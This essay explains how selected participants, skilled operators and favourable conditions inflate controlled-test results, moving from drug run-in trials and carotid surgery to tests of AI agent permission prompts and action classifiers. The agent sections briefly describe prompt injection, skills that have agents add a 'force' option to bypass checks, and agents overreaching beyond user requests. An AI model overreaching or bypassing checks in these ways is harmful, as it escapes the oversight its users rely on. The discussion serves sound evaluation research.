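# How selected participants and expert operators inflate the results of controlled tests, from medical trials to AI agent safeguards

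## What it means for a test result to be inflated

In a controlled test, the testers measure how well something works while deciding who takes part, who does the work and under what conditions. The best-known kind is the randomised trial in medicine, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. Engineers run controlled tests on vehicles and robots, and software companies now run them on the safeguards that keep AI systems from doing damage. Control lets testers attribute a result to the thing they are testing rather than to something else happening at the time. But the people they choose may be unlike the patients, surgeons, drivers or users who come afterwards, so a result that is accurate for the test's participants can be a poor forecast for everyone else.

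Medicine distinguishes a treatment's efficacy, the extent to which it does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, from its effectiveness, the extent to which it does so under the usual circumstances of practice. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, credits both terms to the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Haynes adds that almost all clinical trials measure efficacy, since they tend to enrol patients with a careful diagnosis, no other serious illness and a good chance of following the treatment and responding to it. The terms mean much the same in other fields, where efficacy is how well something works under the controlled conditions of a test and effectiveness is how well it works with ordinary people under ordinary conditions.

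The population of use for a treatment or system is the people, settings and conditions it will meet in ordinary use. Inflation is the amount by which a test result exceeds what the same measure would show in that population. If a drug helps 50 of every 100 trial patients and would help 30 of every 100 patients in ordinary clinics, the inflation is 20 percentage points. A change of measure between the two is a separate, serious problem. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, describes treatments that improved a biological marker but proved useless or harmful when larger trials measured clinical outcomes. Testing a perfectly representative set of patients would not have fixed this.

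The amount can be negative, which means the test result is deflated. *The Concept of Clinical Economics and its Relation with Effectiveness* points out that doctors and patients in ordinary practice can fit a treatment to the individual, which may make it work better there than in the trial.

Inflation is a failure of external validity, which is easy to confuse with a failure of internal validity. Rothwell calls a trial internally valid if its design and conduct eliminate the possibility of bias, and externally valid if its result is relevant to a definable group of patients in a particular clinical setting. *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* (2023) makes a similar division, treating a trial's total error as the sum of error from non-random selection of the sample and error from non-random treatment assignment or later dropout. Flawless randomisation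 with no dropout brings the second part to zero but does not reduce the first. A result can therefore be inflated even when the testers made no mistake in running the test.

### Participants, operators and conditions

A participant is someone testers run the test on or with, such as a patient or a user. An operator is someone whose skill helps produce the result, such as a surgeon or a test driver. The choice of participants, the choice of operators, and favourable conditions can each raise a result on their own.

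In a trial of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, researchers first put 632 patients through a six-week run-in period, a phase before randomisation that is often used to remove people. Only the 215 who had measurably improved on the drug entered the main comparison. Rothwell says this clearly undermines external validity. Even if the doctors and clinics were ordinary, the main comparison covered only the 34% of patients for whom the drug had already seemed to work.

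Rothwell's example of operator selection is a trial of carotid endarterectomy, surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck and prevent strokes. The organisers accepted only surgeons with an excellent safety record, rejected 40% of applicants, and later barred surgeons whose patients did badly. A meta-analysis of 46 surgical case series from the following five years found operative mortality eight times higher than in the trial, and a risk of stroke and death about three times higher. The trial's result would have been inflated even if its patients had perfectly represented all patients.

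The European Carotid Surgery Trial, which studied carotid surgery in patients with recent symptoms, shows how a trial's conditions can inflate its result. The median time from a patient's last symptom to randomisation was more than two months in British centres and about three weeks in Belgian and Dutch ones. Surgery is useful for preventing a stroke only for a short time after symptoms, and the benefit differed greatly between fast and slow centres. A trial run only in Belgium and the Netherlands would have overstated the benefit for British patients, even if its patients and surgeons were average.

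*Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* (Norton, Loudon and colleagues, 2021) describes PRECIS-2, a planning tool that treats the selection of participants and operators as separate choices. Researchers score a planned trial on nine features, from 1 for idealised conditions to 5 for conditions identical to usual care. Eligibility and recruitment concern the participants. Organisation covers staff expertise, training and resources, so it mostly concerns the operators. Setting covers the kind of hospital or clinic. Trials rarely score at the same end of the scale on all nine features, so it is not unusual for a trial to combine ordinary patients with hand-picked surgeons.

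The categories of participant, operator and conditions can overlap. *The fiscal cost of weak governance*, a study of teacher absence in India, cites evidence that programmes with good results under non-governmental organisations may not repeat them when a government takes over. Such an organisation supplies both the staff and their management, so the difference could be called operator skill or favourable conditions, and the choice matters little. In tests of AI agents, a user who answers an agent's requests for permission is both a participant, because the test studies how that user behaves, and an operator, because the user's attention helps prevent harm.

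### Agents, their safeguards and the people involved

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions with tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term for systems that connect a language model to other software so that it can call external tools. An agent that misreads a request can delete a folder or send a confidential file to a stranger, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. A safeguard is a mechanism meant to stop an agent's harmful or irreversible action before it takes effect.

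The simplest safeguard is the permission prompt, a request that a person approve or refuse the agent's next action, such as running a command or changing a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these decisions. How closely people looked depended on their trust in the agent, the time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. A prompt's success rate therefore depends on who is responding and under what conditions.

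An action classifier is a model that decides, instead of the user, whether an agent may take an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in mid-2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent approval prompts and an automatic reviewer that gave them little transparency or control.

Configuration settings determine how much either safeguard can do. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) lists several kinds of settings, including permission modes, lists of actions that the agent may or may not take, and flags that suppress prompts. If a user has allowed every shell command in advance, even an attentive approver will not see a command that wipes the disk before it runs. A "skill", which is a reusable set of instructions for an agent, can also lead the agent to bypass a check without any change of settings, for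 instance by telling it to add a "force" option to a command.

Two rates describe how well a safeguard performs. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses both, calling them the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate, and notes that in practice they trade off against each other. For example, a user who refuses every action has a miss rate of zero but a false-block rate of 100%. Inflation is easier to discuss using the share of dangerous actions caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate, because a higher figure is then better.

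That share depends on at least three people. The user who approves actions decides the cases that come up. The person who configures the agent, who may be the same user or a company administrator, determines which cases come up. The third person is the attacker, who uses prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page or other material the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. When there is an attacker, the share caught depends on their skill. Anthropic lists three other causes of damage, which don't require an attacker: overreach by an agent that is trying to help, honest mistakes about how far an action's effects extend, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. An action classifier removes the approver from most decisions, but the share caught still depends on the person who configures the agent and on any attacker.

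In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who set cautious rules for an AI agent often approved its overreach anyway. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The third group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the first and 14.5 points less than the second. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them for approval. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants had approved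 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. A tester who inspected only the rules would have found them cautious and expected good protection.

### The arithmetic of selection

Whether selection inflates a result, and by how much, is a matter of simple algebra. Let s(x) be the chance that a person of type x enters the test, and e(x) the result for that type. Write E for an average over the population of use. If type x makes up a share p(x) of the population, it makes up a share p(x)·s(x)/E[s] of the test, since types that enter more readily take up more of the places. The test average is therefore E[s·e]/E[s]. Subtract the population average E[e], and what remains is

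test average − population average = Cov(s, e) / E[s]

where Cov(s, e), the covariance, is E[s·e] − E[s]·E[e]. It is positive when the types that enter more readily also tend to have better results. Andrews and Oster (2017), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, derive an equivalent expression for the average effect of a treatment in a randomised trial.

Suppose that a permission prompt has two types of user. The figures are invented.

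| | Careful users | Hurried users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population of use | 20% | 80% |
| Dangerous actions caught | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of entering the test | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Resulting share of the test | 71% | 29% |

The population catches 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% of dangerous actions. The average chance of entering is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, and the covariance is 0.036. Dividing the covariance by the average chance of entering gives 0.257, or about 26 percentage points. Adding this to the true figure of 20% gives a test result of about 46%, more than double the true figure, even though nobody cheated and the testers recorded every number correctly.

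If both types have the same chance of entering, whether 0.5 or 0.05, the covariance is zero and the test result is 20%, apart from random variation. A low participation rate distorts the result only when participation differs between types whose results also differ. If the chances are reversed, with careful users entering at 0.05 and hurried ones at 0.5, the result is about 11%, which makes the prompt look worse than it is.

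The inflation is the product of three factors, because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The factors are the standard deviation of results across the population, the standard deviation of the chance of entering divided by its average, and the correlation between results and the chance of entering. In the example they are 0.20, 1.29 and 1, and their product is the same 0.257. If any factor is zero, there is no inflation. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, following Olsen, Orr, Bell and Stuart, gives these factors for trials that select sites instead of people.

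For permission prompts, the first factor is unlikely to be zero. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that the autonomy developers gave their coding agents varied much more between developers than between activities, and that developers who watched an agent's output and interrupted when needed reviewed its approval requests less closely. Granting autonomy is different from catching dangers, but people who differ so much in how much autonomy they grant probably also differ in how many dangers they catch. For an action classifier, the first factor could be zero. If the classifier stops the same commands regardless of who is using the agent, a company can test it on its own engineers without this factor inflating the result. However, engineers may also give their agents different work than other people do, in which case the commands will differ.

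The correlation is the hard factor to guess, and evidence from outside medicine is mixed. Andrews and Oster cite Allcott (2015), which found that the energy-saving programme Opower had larger effects at early sites than at later ones, even after adjusting for observable differences. A likely explanation, from the Indian study of teacher absence, is that partner organisations are more willing to have a programme rigorously evaluated in places where they expect it to succeed. *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations* examined how officials picked districts for employment and welfare pilots in England. Districts with large caseloads were much more likely to be selected, so the sample was far from random, but the study rejected the hypothesis that officials had oversampled districts likely to enhance the effect. Its author concedes that the study defined such districts very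 narrowly.

The formula assumes that a person of type x does as well in the test as in ordinary use, but test conditions can change how well they do. A user who knows that somebody is watching may read each prompt twice, while a paid tester in a mock project has nothing at stake and may not read them at all. Let t(x) be the result for type x under test conditions. The inflation then has a second term, the average of t(x) − e(x) over the people in the test, which is added to the first. If observation raises careful users from 60% to 70% and hurried ones from 10% to 30%, the test result in the example rises from 46% to 59%. A perfectly representative sample would remove only the first term. Selecting participants affects the first term, while favourable conditions and training that operators get only for the test mostly affect the second. Andrews and Oster limit their method to trials whose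 participants are a subset of the target population, and they leave extrapolation to different circumstances outside its scope.

### Making the rival look worse

Many tests measure the difference between two products' results, and anything that lowers the rival's result widens that difference. The comparison can therefore mislead even when the favoured product's figure is accurate. Rothwell mentions drug trials in which the control group received a particularly low dose of the comparator drug, or care that otherwise fell short of the best current practice. This makes the new drug look better by comparison, even though it cures no more patients.

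The same can happen with safeguards. An action classifier might catch 55% of dangerous actions regardless of the user, while the permission prompt from the earlier example catches 20% among actual users. The classifier's true lead is 35 percentage points. In a test that over-represents careful users, the prompt catches 46% and the lead shrinks to 9 points. In a test that over-represents hurried users, the prompt catches 11% and the lead grows to 44 points. A test that inflates the prompt's result therefore understates the benefit of replacing the prompt with the classifier, and vice versa.

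The example resembles a real dispute. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the company's classifier partly by comparing it with paid testers, who answered permission prompts in a study environment rather than on their own projects. The comparison makes the classifier look better than it should if those testers were less watchful than developers guarding their own work, but not if they were about as watchful.

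### The argument from older fields to AI agents

The suspicion that tests of agent safeguards are inflated rests on an argument in four steps.

1. In older fields, selected participants and skilled operators inflate test results.
2. Tests of agent safeguards also use selected people: developers, paid testers, and red teams, which are people or programs that a company employs to attack its system and find the weaknesses.
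3. What these people do differently changes the result.
4. So the results of agent safeguard tests are inflated.

Step 1 supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because surgeons and software are different enough that a gap in one proves nothing about the other. The older fields can still give a rough sense of how often selection produces a gap, how large the gap tends to be, and which kinds of selection don't matter. Step 2 is a factual question about who operated the system during the test.

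The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is too weak as it stands to support the conclusion. A difference in behaviour could raise or lower the result, and step 4 holds only if the result goes up. It may not always do so. Developers may recognise a destructive command that an office worker would not, which would raise the share caught, or they may have approved so many harmless commands that they no longer look, which would lower it. Red teams search for failures, so a safeguard may well do worse against them than against the attacks most users will meet, unless real attackers are more patient or better funded than the team. The sign of the covariance can differ between groups of testers, and for the same group it can differ between a prompt and a classifier.

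## Medical trials that select patients who follow the treatment

Medical researchers have long selected trial patients for adherence, meaning how closely they follow the treatment as prescribed. Patients who don't take their medicine get little benefit from it, so a trial that excludes them should report a larger benefit than ordinary clinics will see. This reasoning is sound, but the difference in benefit is smaller and harder to detect than the best-known examples suggest.

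### How a trial narrows its patients

PARADIGM-HF, a trial that compared the heart failure drug sacubitril–valsartan with the older drug enalapril, narrowed its patients in four steps, described in *Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure* (McMurray, Packer and colleagues, 2014). The first step was to apply the eligibility rules. Patients had to be adults with symptoms and a weakly pumping heart, and they had to have taken a steady dose of enalapril or a similar drug for at least four weeks. The rules excluded anyone with low blood pressure, poor kidney function or a history of unacceptable side effects on such drugs. So before anyone took a trial drug, the selection already favoured people who tolerated this kind of treatment.

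Consent was the second step. Every participant agreed in writing, and the published count omits people who declined because it starts at the third step, the run-in period. During the run-in, patients took enalapril for about two weeks and then sacubitril–valsartan for four to six. Of the 10,521 people who entered the run-in, 2,079 never reached randomisation. Of the 10,513 who started enalapril, 1,138 left because of adverse events, 591 while taking enalapril and 547 while taking sacubitril–valsartan. The remaining 8,442 were randomised in the last step, which made the two groups similar to each other, but both still excluded the fifth of patients who had already left.

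Most trials do not have a run-in. *Pre-randomization run-in periods in randomized controlled trials of chronic diseases* (Collister, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) examined 262 reports of long-term drug trials published in four leading medical journals between 2011 and 2016. Forty-eight of them (18%) had a run-in, including 9 of 20 reports on diabetes and about a third of those on cardiovascular disease, but only 2 of 37 on cancer. The 48 reports covered 42 separate trials. The run-in was used to remove people who did not adhere in 18 trials, to confirm that patients met the entry criteria in 18, and to remove people who could not tolerate the treatment in 15 (some trials had several reasons). In the median trial, 77% of those who began the run-in were randomised.

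Trials select patients who follow the treatment to increase statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect an effect that exists. In a trial of cinacalcet in patients with kidney failure, cited by Collister and colleagues, 62% of the treated group stopped taking the drug and a fifth of the placebo group started taking it. Partly for that reason, the trial's calculated power fell from about 90% to 54%. Enrolling more patients would restore the power, but it costs more than screening patients for a few weeks.

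### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of untreated people have a heart attack within five years, and that a drug halves the risk for anyone who takes it. If 1,000 patients all take the drug, 50 have heart attacks instead of 100. If only 700 take it, 65 have heart attacks (35 who took the drug and 30 who didn't). The drug still halves the risk for those who take it, but the relative risk (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The number needed to treat (how many patients a doctor must treat to prevent one heart attack) rises from 20 to about 29.

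Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea (1998), in *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials*, put this in general form. If a is the share of patients who adhere, then

relative risk in everyone = a × (relative risk in adherers) + (1 − a)

number needed to treat in everyone = (number needed to treat in adherers) / a

If a run-in removed the 300, the trial would report 0.50, while a clinic that treated all 1,000 would see 0.65. In terms of the covariance formula, the run-in makes entry to the trial depend on the trait that improves the result.

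Adherence in ordinary use can be far below 70%. *Long-term effectiveness of ACE inhibitors or angiotensin receptor blockers in myocardial infarction* reports that heart attack survivors' adherence to drugs of the kind tested in PARADIGM-HF was 45.6% after five years.

### The argument against run-ins

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues accepted that trials with run-ins are internally valid, but objected that doctors cannot tell which patients the results apply to. Doctors can check whether a patient matches a trial's age range or diagnosis, but studies show that they are poor at predicting who will take the tablets, and nobody knows in advance who will tolerate them. Doctors therefore prescribe to everyone, and the trial overstates the benefit and understates the harm for this wider group.

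Trials of carvedilol, a heart failure drug that can make patients worse when they first take it, show the understatement of harm most clearly. In a large American trial, adverse reactions led 5.7% of patients on carvedilol to stop treatment, against 7.8% on placebo, which makes the drug appear easier to tolerate than placebo. But adverse events had already removed 67 people during the run-in, when all participants took carvedilol, and seven of them died. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues added the 60 non-fatal cases back and attributed them all to the drug. This gave a rate of 5.1 per 1,000 patient-weeks on carvedilol against 2.8 on placebo. They call this the least favourable scenario, because the run-in had no comparison group and the disease itself must have caused some of the events. Patients on carvedilol still died less often than those on placebo when the seven run-in deaths were counted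 against the drug.

A run-in on the active drug can also change what the trial tests. The tacrine trial selected Alzheimer's patients who improved on the drug, then switched half of them to placebo. Their mental function fell below its starting level, apparently as a reaction to withdrawal, which widened the gap between the groups. Such a trial measures the effect of stopping a drug, which may be much larger than the effect of starting it. Patients taken off the heart drug digoxin had 5.9 times the risk of worsening heart failure compared with those who stayed on it. In another trial, patients who started digoxin had a 28% lower risk of going into hospital than those who did not, but lived no longer.

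The same paper also describes a run-in that made a trial more useful. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and continued the drugs if the irregular beats went away. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial copied this practice in its run-in and randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. More patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Without the run-in, doctors could have argued that the drugs had not suppressed the irregular beats in the patients who died. A run-in inflates a result only if it makes the trial's patients less like the people doctors will treat.

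### Aspirin and heart failure

Critics of run-ins usually cite two aspirin trials in doctors. The Physicians' Health Study, in the United States, used an 18-week run-in that excluded 33% of its subjects. Adherence among the rest was 90%, and aspirin cut their risk of a heart attack to 0.56 times the risk on placebo. A British trial without such a run-in had 70% adherence and found a relative risk of 0.97, which is practically no effect.

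Dilution cannot explain the whole gap between the American trial's relative risk of 0.56 and the British trial's 0.97. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues applied their formula to the American trial, assuming that the excluded third had been randomised and would not have benefited from aspirin. The relative risk rose to 0.71, well under half the distance to 0.97, and the number needed to treat for a year rose from 541 to 807. If the benefit instead shrinks in proportion to recorded adherence, a 44% reduction at 90% adherence becomes a reduction of about 34% at 70%, or a relative risk of 0.66. That is still below the British trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.24.

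Fralick, Avorn and colleagues (2018), in *Application and impact of run-in studies*, propose that the American subjects had a different baseline risk of heart attack. This explanation is also incomplete, because a difference in baseline risk changes how many heart attacks a drug prevents, but changes the relative risk only if aspirin's proportional effect depends on baseline risk. Fralick and colleagues did not test that on the aspirin data. The two trials differed in country, subjects and adherence as well as in the run-in, so they are poor evidence for any single explanation.

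PARADIGM-HF had a smaller effect and a better-documented run-in. By the end of the trial, 21.8% of patients on sacubitril–valsartan had died of cardiovascular causes or been hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 26.5% on enalapril, a relative risk of 0.82. Under the pessimistic assumption that everyone who left during the run-in would have gained nothing from the new drug over the old one, the dilution formula gives a relative risk of about 0.86, which still favors the new drug.

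Milton Packer, one of the trial's leaders, and the physician Vinay Prasad argued over the design in *Perspectives on PARADIGM-HF* (2014), a discussion on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s website. Packer said the run-in closely resembles practice, because doctors do not keep patients on a drug they cannot tolerate. Prasad replied that a doctor wants to know which drug to start with. Testing that would mean randomising patients at the beginning, letting doctors switch those who did badly, and counting everyone in the results. PARADIGM-HF instead tested whether patients who had tolerated both drugs should stay on the new one or go back to the old. Packer's defence works for the second half of the run-in, when patients took the new drug. It works less well for the first half, because the trial removed patients who could not tolerate enalapril, and they are obvious candidates for a replacement.

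The selection probably matters more for side effects. Nearly all the patients who took sacubitril–valsartan in PARADIGM-HF's run-in had just shown that they could tolerate enalapril, and adverse events removed 5.8% of them. Fewer than 1% of the patients who were then randomised were in the most severe class of heart failure. Medicom, a medical conference publisher, reports that in a later trial of patients in that class, 18% of eligible patients could not tolerate even a low dose of sacubitril–valsartan during a short run-in, and 29% of those who went on to take it stopped during the trial.

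### Comparing trials with and without run-ins

A single trial cannot show how much run-ins inflate results in general, so several teams have compared groups of trials. Fralick and colleagues found 88 trials with a run-in and 18 without for four diabetes drugs from one class, the DPP-4 inhibitors. HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels over recent months, fell by 0.70 percentage points in trials with a run-in and by 0.76 in trials without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Serious adverse events affected 4% of patients in trials with a run-in and 3% in trials without one. If anything, both differences count against the argument made in 1998.

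The comparison has several weaknesses. About three-quarters of the run-ins used a placebo, and those that used an active drug mostly used metformin, an older diabetes medicine, so hardly any could have removed people who reacted badly to the drug under test. The trials lasted only about 30 weeks on average, which left little time for adherence to decline. Eighteen trials without a run-in may be too few to reveal a modest difference. Those 18 were also less rigorously designed, since only a third were double-blind (neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug), compared with 98% of the trials with run-ins. And 84% of the trials with run-ins did not report why people dropped out, so nobody knows how many of them were poor adherers.

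In *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (2022), Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues collected 177 trials of drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes, with 668,901 patients in total, and matched trials that had run-ins with similar trials that did not. The relative risk of a cardiovascular event was 0.83 in trials with a run-in and 0.88 in trials without. The ratio of the matched results was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.01, so the difference could be due to chance. There was also no clear difference between the two groups of trials in side effects that made patients stop the drug.

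This is the best evidence that run-ins do little harm. It rules out a large average inflation in this field, but not the small one that arithmetic predicts. The typical run-in in these trials excluded about 13% of patients. If the treatment would not have helped those patients, a relative risk of 0.83 among the rest becomes 0.85 for everyone, and the ratio of the two is 0.97. That ratio is well inside the interval, and so is 1, which would mean that run-ins have no effect. The same calculation gives a ratio of 0.79 for the Physicians' Health Study, which excluded a third of its subjects and reported a much larger effect.

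A smaller comparison gives the 1998 argument slight support. *Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia* (Hulshof, Zuidema and colleagues, 2019) found slightly greater efficacy and a lower risk of drowsiness in trials with run-ins. The odds ratio for drowsiness against placebo was 2.8 in those trials and 3.5 in trials without run-ins. But only four trials without a run-in reported drowsiness, and the interval around the 3.5 ran from 1.2 to 10.7. *Run-in Periods* (Lais, 2026) cautions that the individual matched comparisons behind Murphy's average differed in both directions. The average therefore does not show that the run-in made no difference in any particular landmark trial.

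Many run-ins may also fail to select reliable patients, and so inflate results very little. In the trials that Collister and colleagues reviewed, median adherence after randomisation was 86% with a run-in and 89% without, among the minority of reports that gave a figure. However, researchers may use run-ins where they expect poor adherence, which would hide some of the run-ins' effect on adherence.

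### The healthy-adherer effect

The dilution formula assumes that people who skip their tablets have the same underlying risk as people who take them. The Coronary Drug Project, which tested drugs that alter blood fats in men who had survived a heart attack, showed how wrong this can be. Curt Furberg's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* (James Lind Library, 2009) gives the five-year death rates for one of the drugs, clofibrate.

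| | Took at least 80% of the tablets | Took less | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

In both rows, men who took their tablets faithfully died less often than men who did not. The gap is slightly larger in the second row, where the tablets were dummies and did not prevent 13 deaths per 100 men. The faithful men were at lower risk for other reasons, so the first row is not good evidence that clofibrate saves the lives of men who take it properly. The reliable comparison is between the two full groups, whose death rates differ by little more than one percentage point.

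*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) mentions that the project had a run-in period, in which all the men were given a placebo for two months. Only those who took at least 80% of it could enter the trial. The averages in the table imply that about a third of them later fell below that level, so adherence over two months was a weak guide to adherence over five years.

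Other trials had similar results. In a trial of aspirin after a heart attack, 5% to 6% of good adherers died, compared with 22% of poor adherers, and the figures were nearly the same for aspirin and placebo. In a meta-analysis that Furberg cites, good adherers had 0.56 times the odds of death of poor adherers when the tablets were placebo, and 0.55 times when they were real drugs. But when the drugs were harmful, good adherers had 2.9 times the odds of death of poor adherers. Good adherers tend to be at lower risk, but they also get a larger dose, and the harm from a larger dose of a harmful drug can outweigh that advantage.

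Patients who take their treatment as directed may differ from those who don't for several reasons. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects* points out that someone who takes trial tablets on schedule probably also takes blood pressure tablets on schedule. Such patients may be more conscientious outside medicine too. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study in which better adherence went with fewer road and workplace accidents. Poor adherence can also be a result of poor health rather than its cause, since people who fall seriously ill may stop taking their tablets.

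Patients who receive a treatment can differ from those who don't for reasons unrelated to their character. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) describes a trial of vitamin A in 450 Indonesian villages, where the supply system failed to reach a fifth of the children due to receive it. Infant deaths fell by about 40% across everyone assigned the vitamin, but by more than 70% among the children it could reach. If the missed children had faced the same risk of death as the others, a 70% reduction among those reached would have meant a 56% reduction overall. For the overall reduction to be only 40%, the missed fifth must have accounted for over two-fifths of the deaths that would have happened without vitamin A, which means they were already at higher risk than the children who were reached.

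Murray and Hernán reanalysed the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project with newer methods that accounted for changes in each man's health and habits during the trial. Earlier adjustment for 40 characteristics recorded at the start had barely changed the gap in deaths between adherers and non-adherers, and researchers long took this as proof that no statistical adjustment could make the two groups comparable. Murray and Hernán's first reanalysis reduced the gap from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5, and the main analysis in their second put it at almost exactly zero. The second estimate is imprecise, with an interval of about 12 points either way, but it suggests that the advantage of good adherers is largely explained by differences a trial can record if it keeps recording them after the start.

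The healthy-adherer effect means that relative risk needs a larger correction for run-ins. In the Coronary Drug Project, poor adherers on placebo died at roughly 1.9 times the rate of good adherers. If the third of doctors whom the Physicians' Health Study excluded had 1.9 times the heart attack risk of the rest, the relative risk for everyone would be 0.77 instead of 0.71. The number needed to treat would stay at 807, because the additional heart attacks would occur with or without aspirin.

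Randomisation protects a comparison between two groups because it puts low-risk people in both, but it doesn't protect a rate measured in one group. Comparing the 15.0% death rate of men who faithfully took clofibrate with the 19.4% rate of all men on placebo would make a useless drug appear to save about four lives in every hundred. The share of dangerous actions that users catch with a permission prompt is also a rate for one group, so careful volunteers inflate it and no second group offsets the effect.

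## Specialist operators in surgery and diagnostic testing

Selected operators may treat only one group in a trial, whereas randomisation puts selected patients in both. In a trial comparing surgery with tablets, expert surgeons improve results only in the surgical group, so their skill adds directly to the measured benefit of surgery.

How much the operator matters depends on the treatment. A tablet works the same whether a professor or a trainee hands it over, because the factory fixes its contents. The prescriber can still affect the result, for instance by choosing the dose or persuading the patient to keep taking it. A surgeon has to perform an operation afresh each time, and can do it badly. A home diagnostic test falls between the two, because the factory supplies the chemistry but the user collects the sample and reads the result. Among the safeguards for AI agents, a permission prompt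 is more like an operation than an action classifier is, because a person has to judge each request. The classifier is more like a tablet.

### Separating the operator from the patient

The operator's contribution to a test result is the change that would follow if the patients stayed the same and ordinary operators replaced the selected ones. Patient selection is the reverse, a change of patients with the same operators. Let r(P, O) be the result that operators O achieve with patients P. The gap between a trial and ordinary use then splits into two parts:

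r(trial patients, trial operators) − r(ordinary patients, ordinary operators)

= [r(trial patients, trial operators) − r(ordinary patients, trial operators)]

\+ [r(ordinary patients, trial operators) − r(ordinary patients, ordinary operators)]

The first bracket is the effect of patient selection and the second is the operator's contribution. The first bracket also includes the effect of favourable conditions, such as closer monitoring, if those conditions end when the trial's operators return to ordinary work. Researchers cannot calculate either bracket from the trial alone, because it does not measure how its operators perform with ordinary patients.

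### Carotid surgery inside and outside the trials

Carotid endarterectomy is meant to prevent strokes, but it can also cause one or kill the patient. Two North American trials showed that the operation does more good than harm in selected patients. NASCET enrolled people with recent symptoms. *Beneficial Effect of Carotid Endarterectomy in Symptomatic Patients with High-Grade Carotid Stenosis*, its report on the most severely narrowed arteries, covers 659 patients who had a minor stroke or a brief warning attack in the previous 120 days. ACAS, which turned away 40% of the surgeons who applied, enrolled people whose narrowed artery had caused no recent symptoms. Only 0.6% of surgical patients in NASCET and 0.1% in ACAS died within 30 days.

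Wennberg and colleagues (1998) measured how the trial hospitals did with ordinary patients. They counted deaths within 30 days among all 113,300 patients who had the operation in 1992 and 1993 under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Eighty-six of the hospitals had taken part in one of the trials. The researchers divided the other 2,613 into three groups by how many of these operations they performed.

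| Hospitals | Deaths within 30 days | Lower risk at trial hospitals, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Trial hospitals | 1.4% | |
| Other hospitals, high volume | 1.7% | 15% |
| Other hospitals, average volume | 1.9% | 25% |
| Other hospitals, low volume | 2.5% | 43% |

The last column comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other recorded differences. The raw death rates give reductions of 18%, 26% and 44%, so the adjustment changes little, and recorded differences between patients probably don't explain why the trial hospitals did better. The advantage over high-volume hospitals is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 31%.

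Medicare patients treated at the trial hospitals outside the trials died at more than twice the NASCET rate and about 14 times the ACAS rate, although the ACAS figure rests on very few deaths. At high-volume hospitals, the risk of death was 1.1 percentage points higher than in NASCET, and moving a patient to a trial hospital would have removed only 0.3 points of that difference. At low-volume hospitals, the difference was 1.9 points, and the move would have removed 1.1. Choosing excellent hospitals therefore explains some of the trials' low mortality, but less than half of it in most comparisons.

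These figures may understate the operator's contribution, because ACAS approved individual surgeons, while a trial hospital's Medicare deaths include patients of surgeons who never applied or were rejected. But Medicare patients may have been older and sicker than trial patients, and they included people with and without symptoms, so neither trial is an exact benchmark. The data cannot separate the effect of selecting surgeons from the effect of these differences between patients.

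Mortality later fell, though not to the trials' level. *Surgeon case volume and 30-day mortality after carotid endarterectomy* (2015) covers 454,717 Medicare operations. In 2001–2002, 1.40% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 1.17% in 2007–2008. Patients were more likely to die if their surgeon had done fewer than ten of these operations in the previous year. But overall mortality fell even as patients got older and the typical surgeon's yearly count dropped from 27 to 21, so practice cannot be the only factor.

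The operator may also be a whole hospital team. In *Indications, Outcomes, and Provider Volumes for Carotid Endarterectomy*, Pine, Cebul and colleagues (1998) followed 678 Medicare patients in Ohio, of whom 4.7% died or had a stroke within 30 days. Patients at busier hospitals had 71% lower odds of death or stroke, even after accounting for how many of the operations their surgeon performed. The researchers found no clear effect of the surgeon's volume, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

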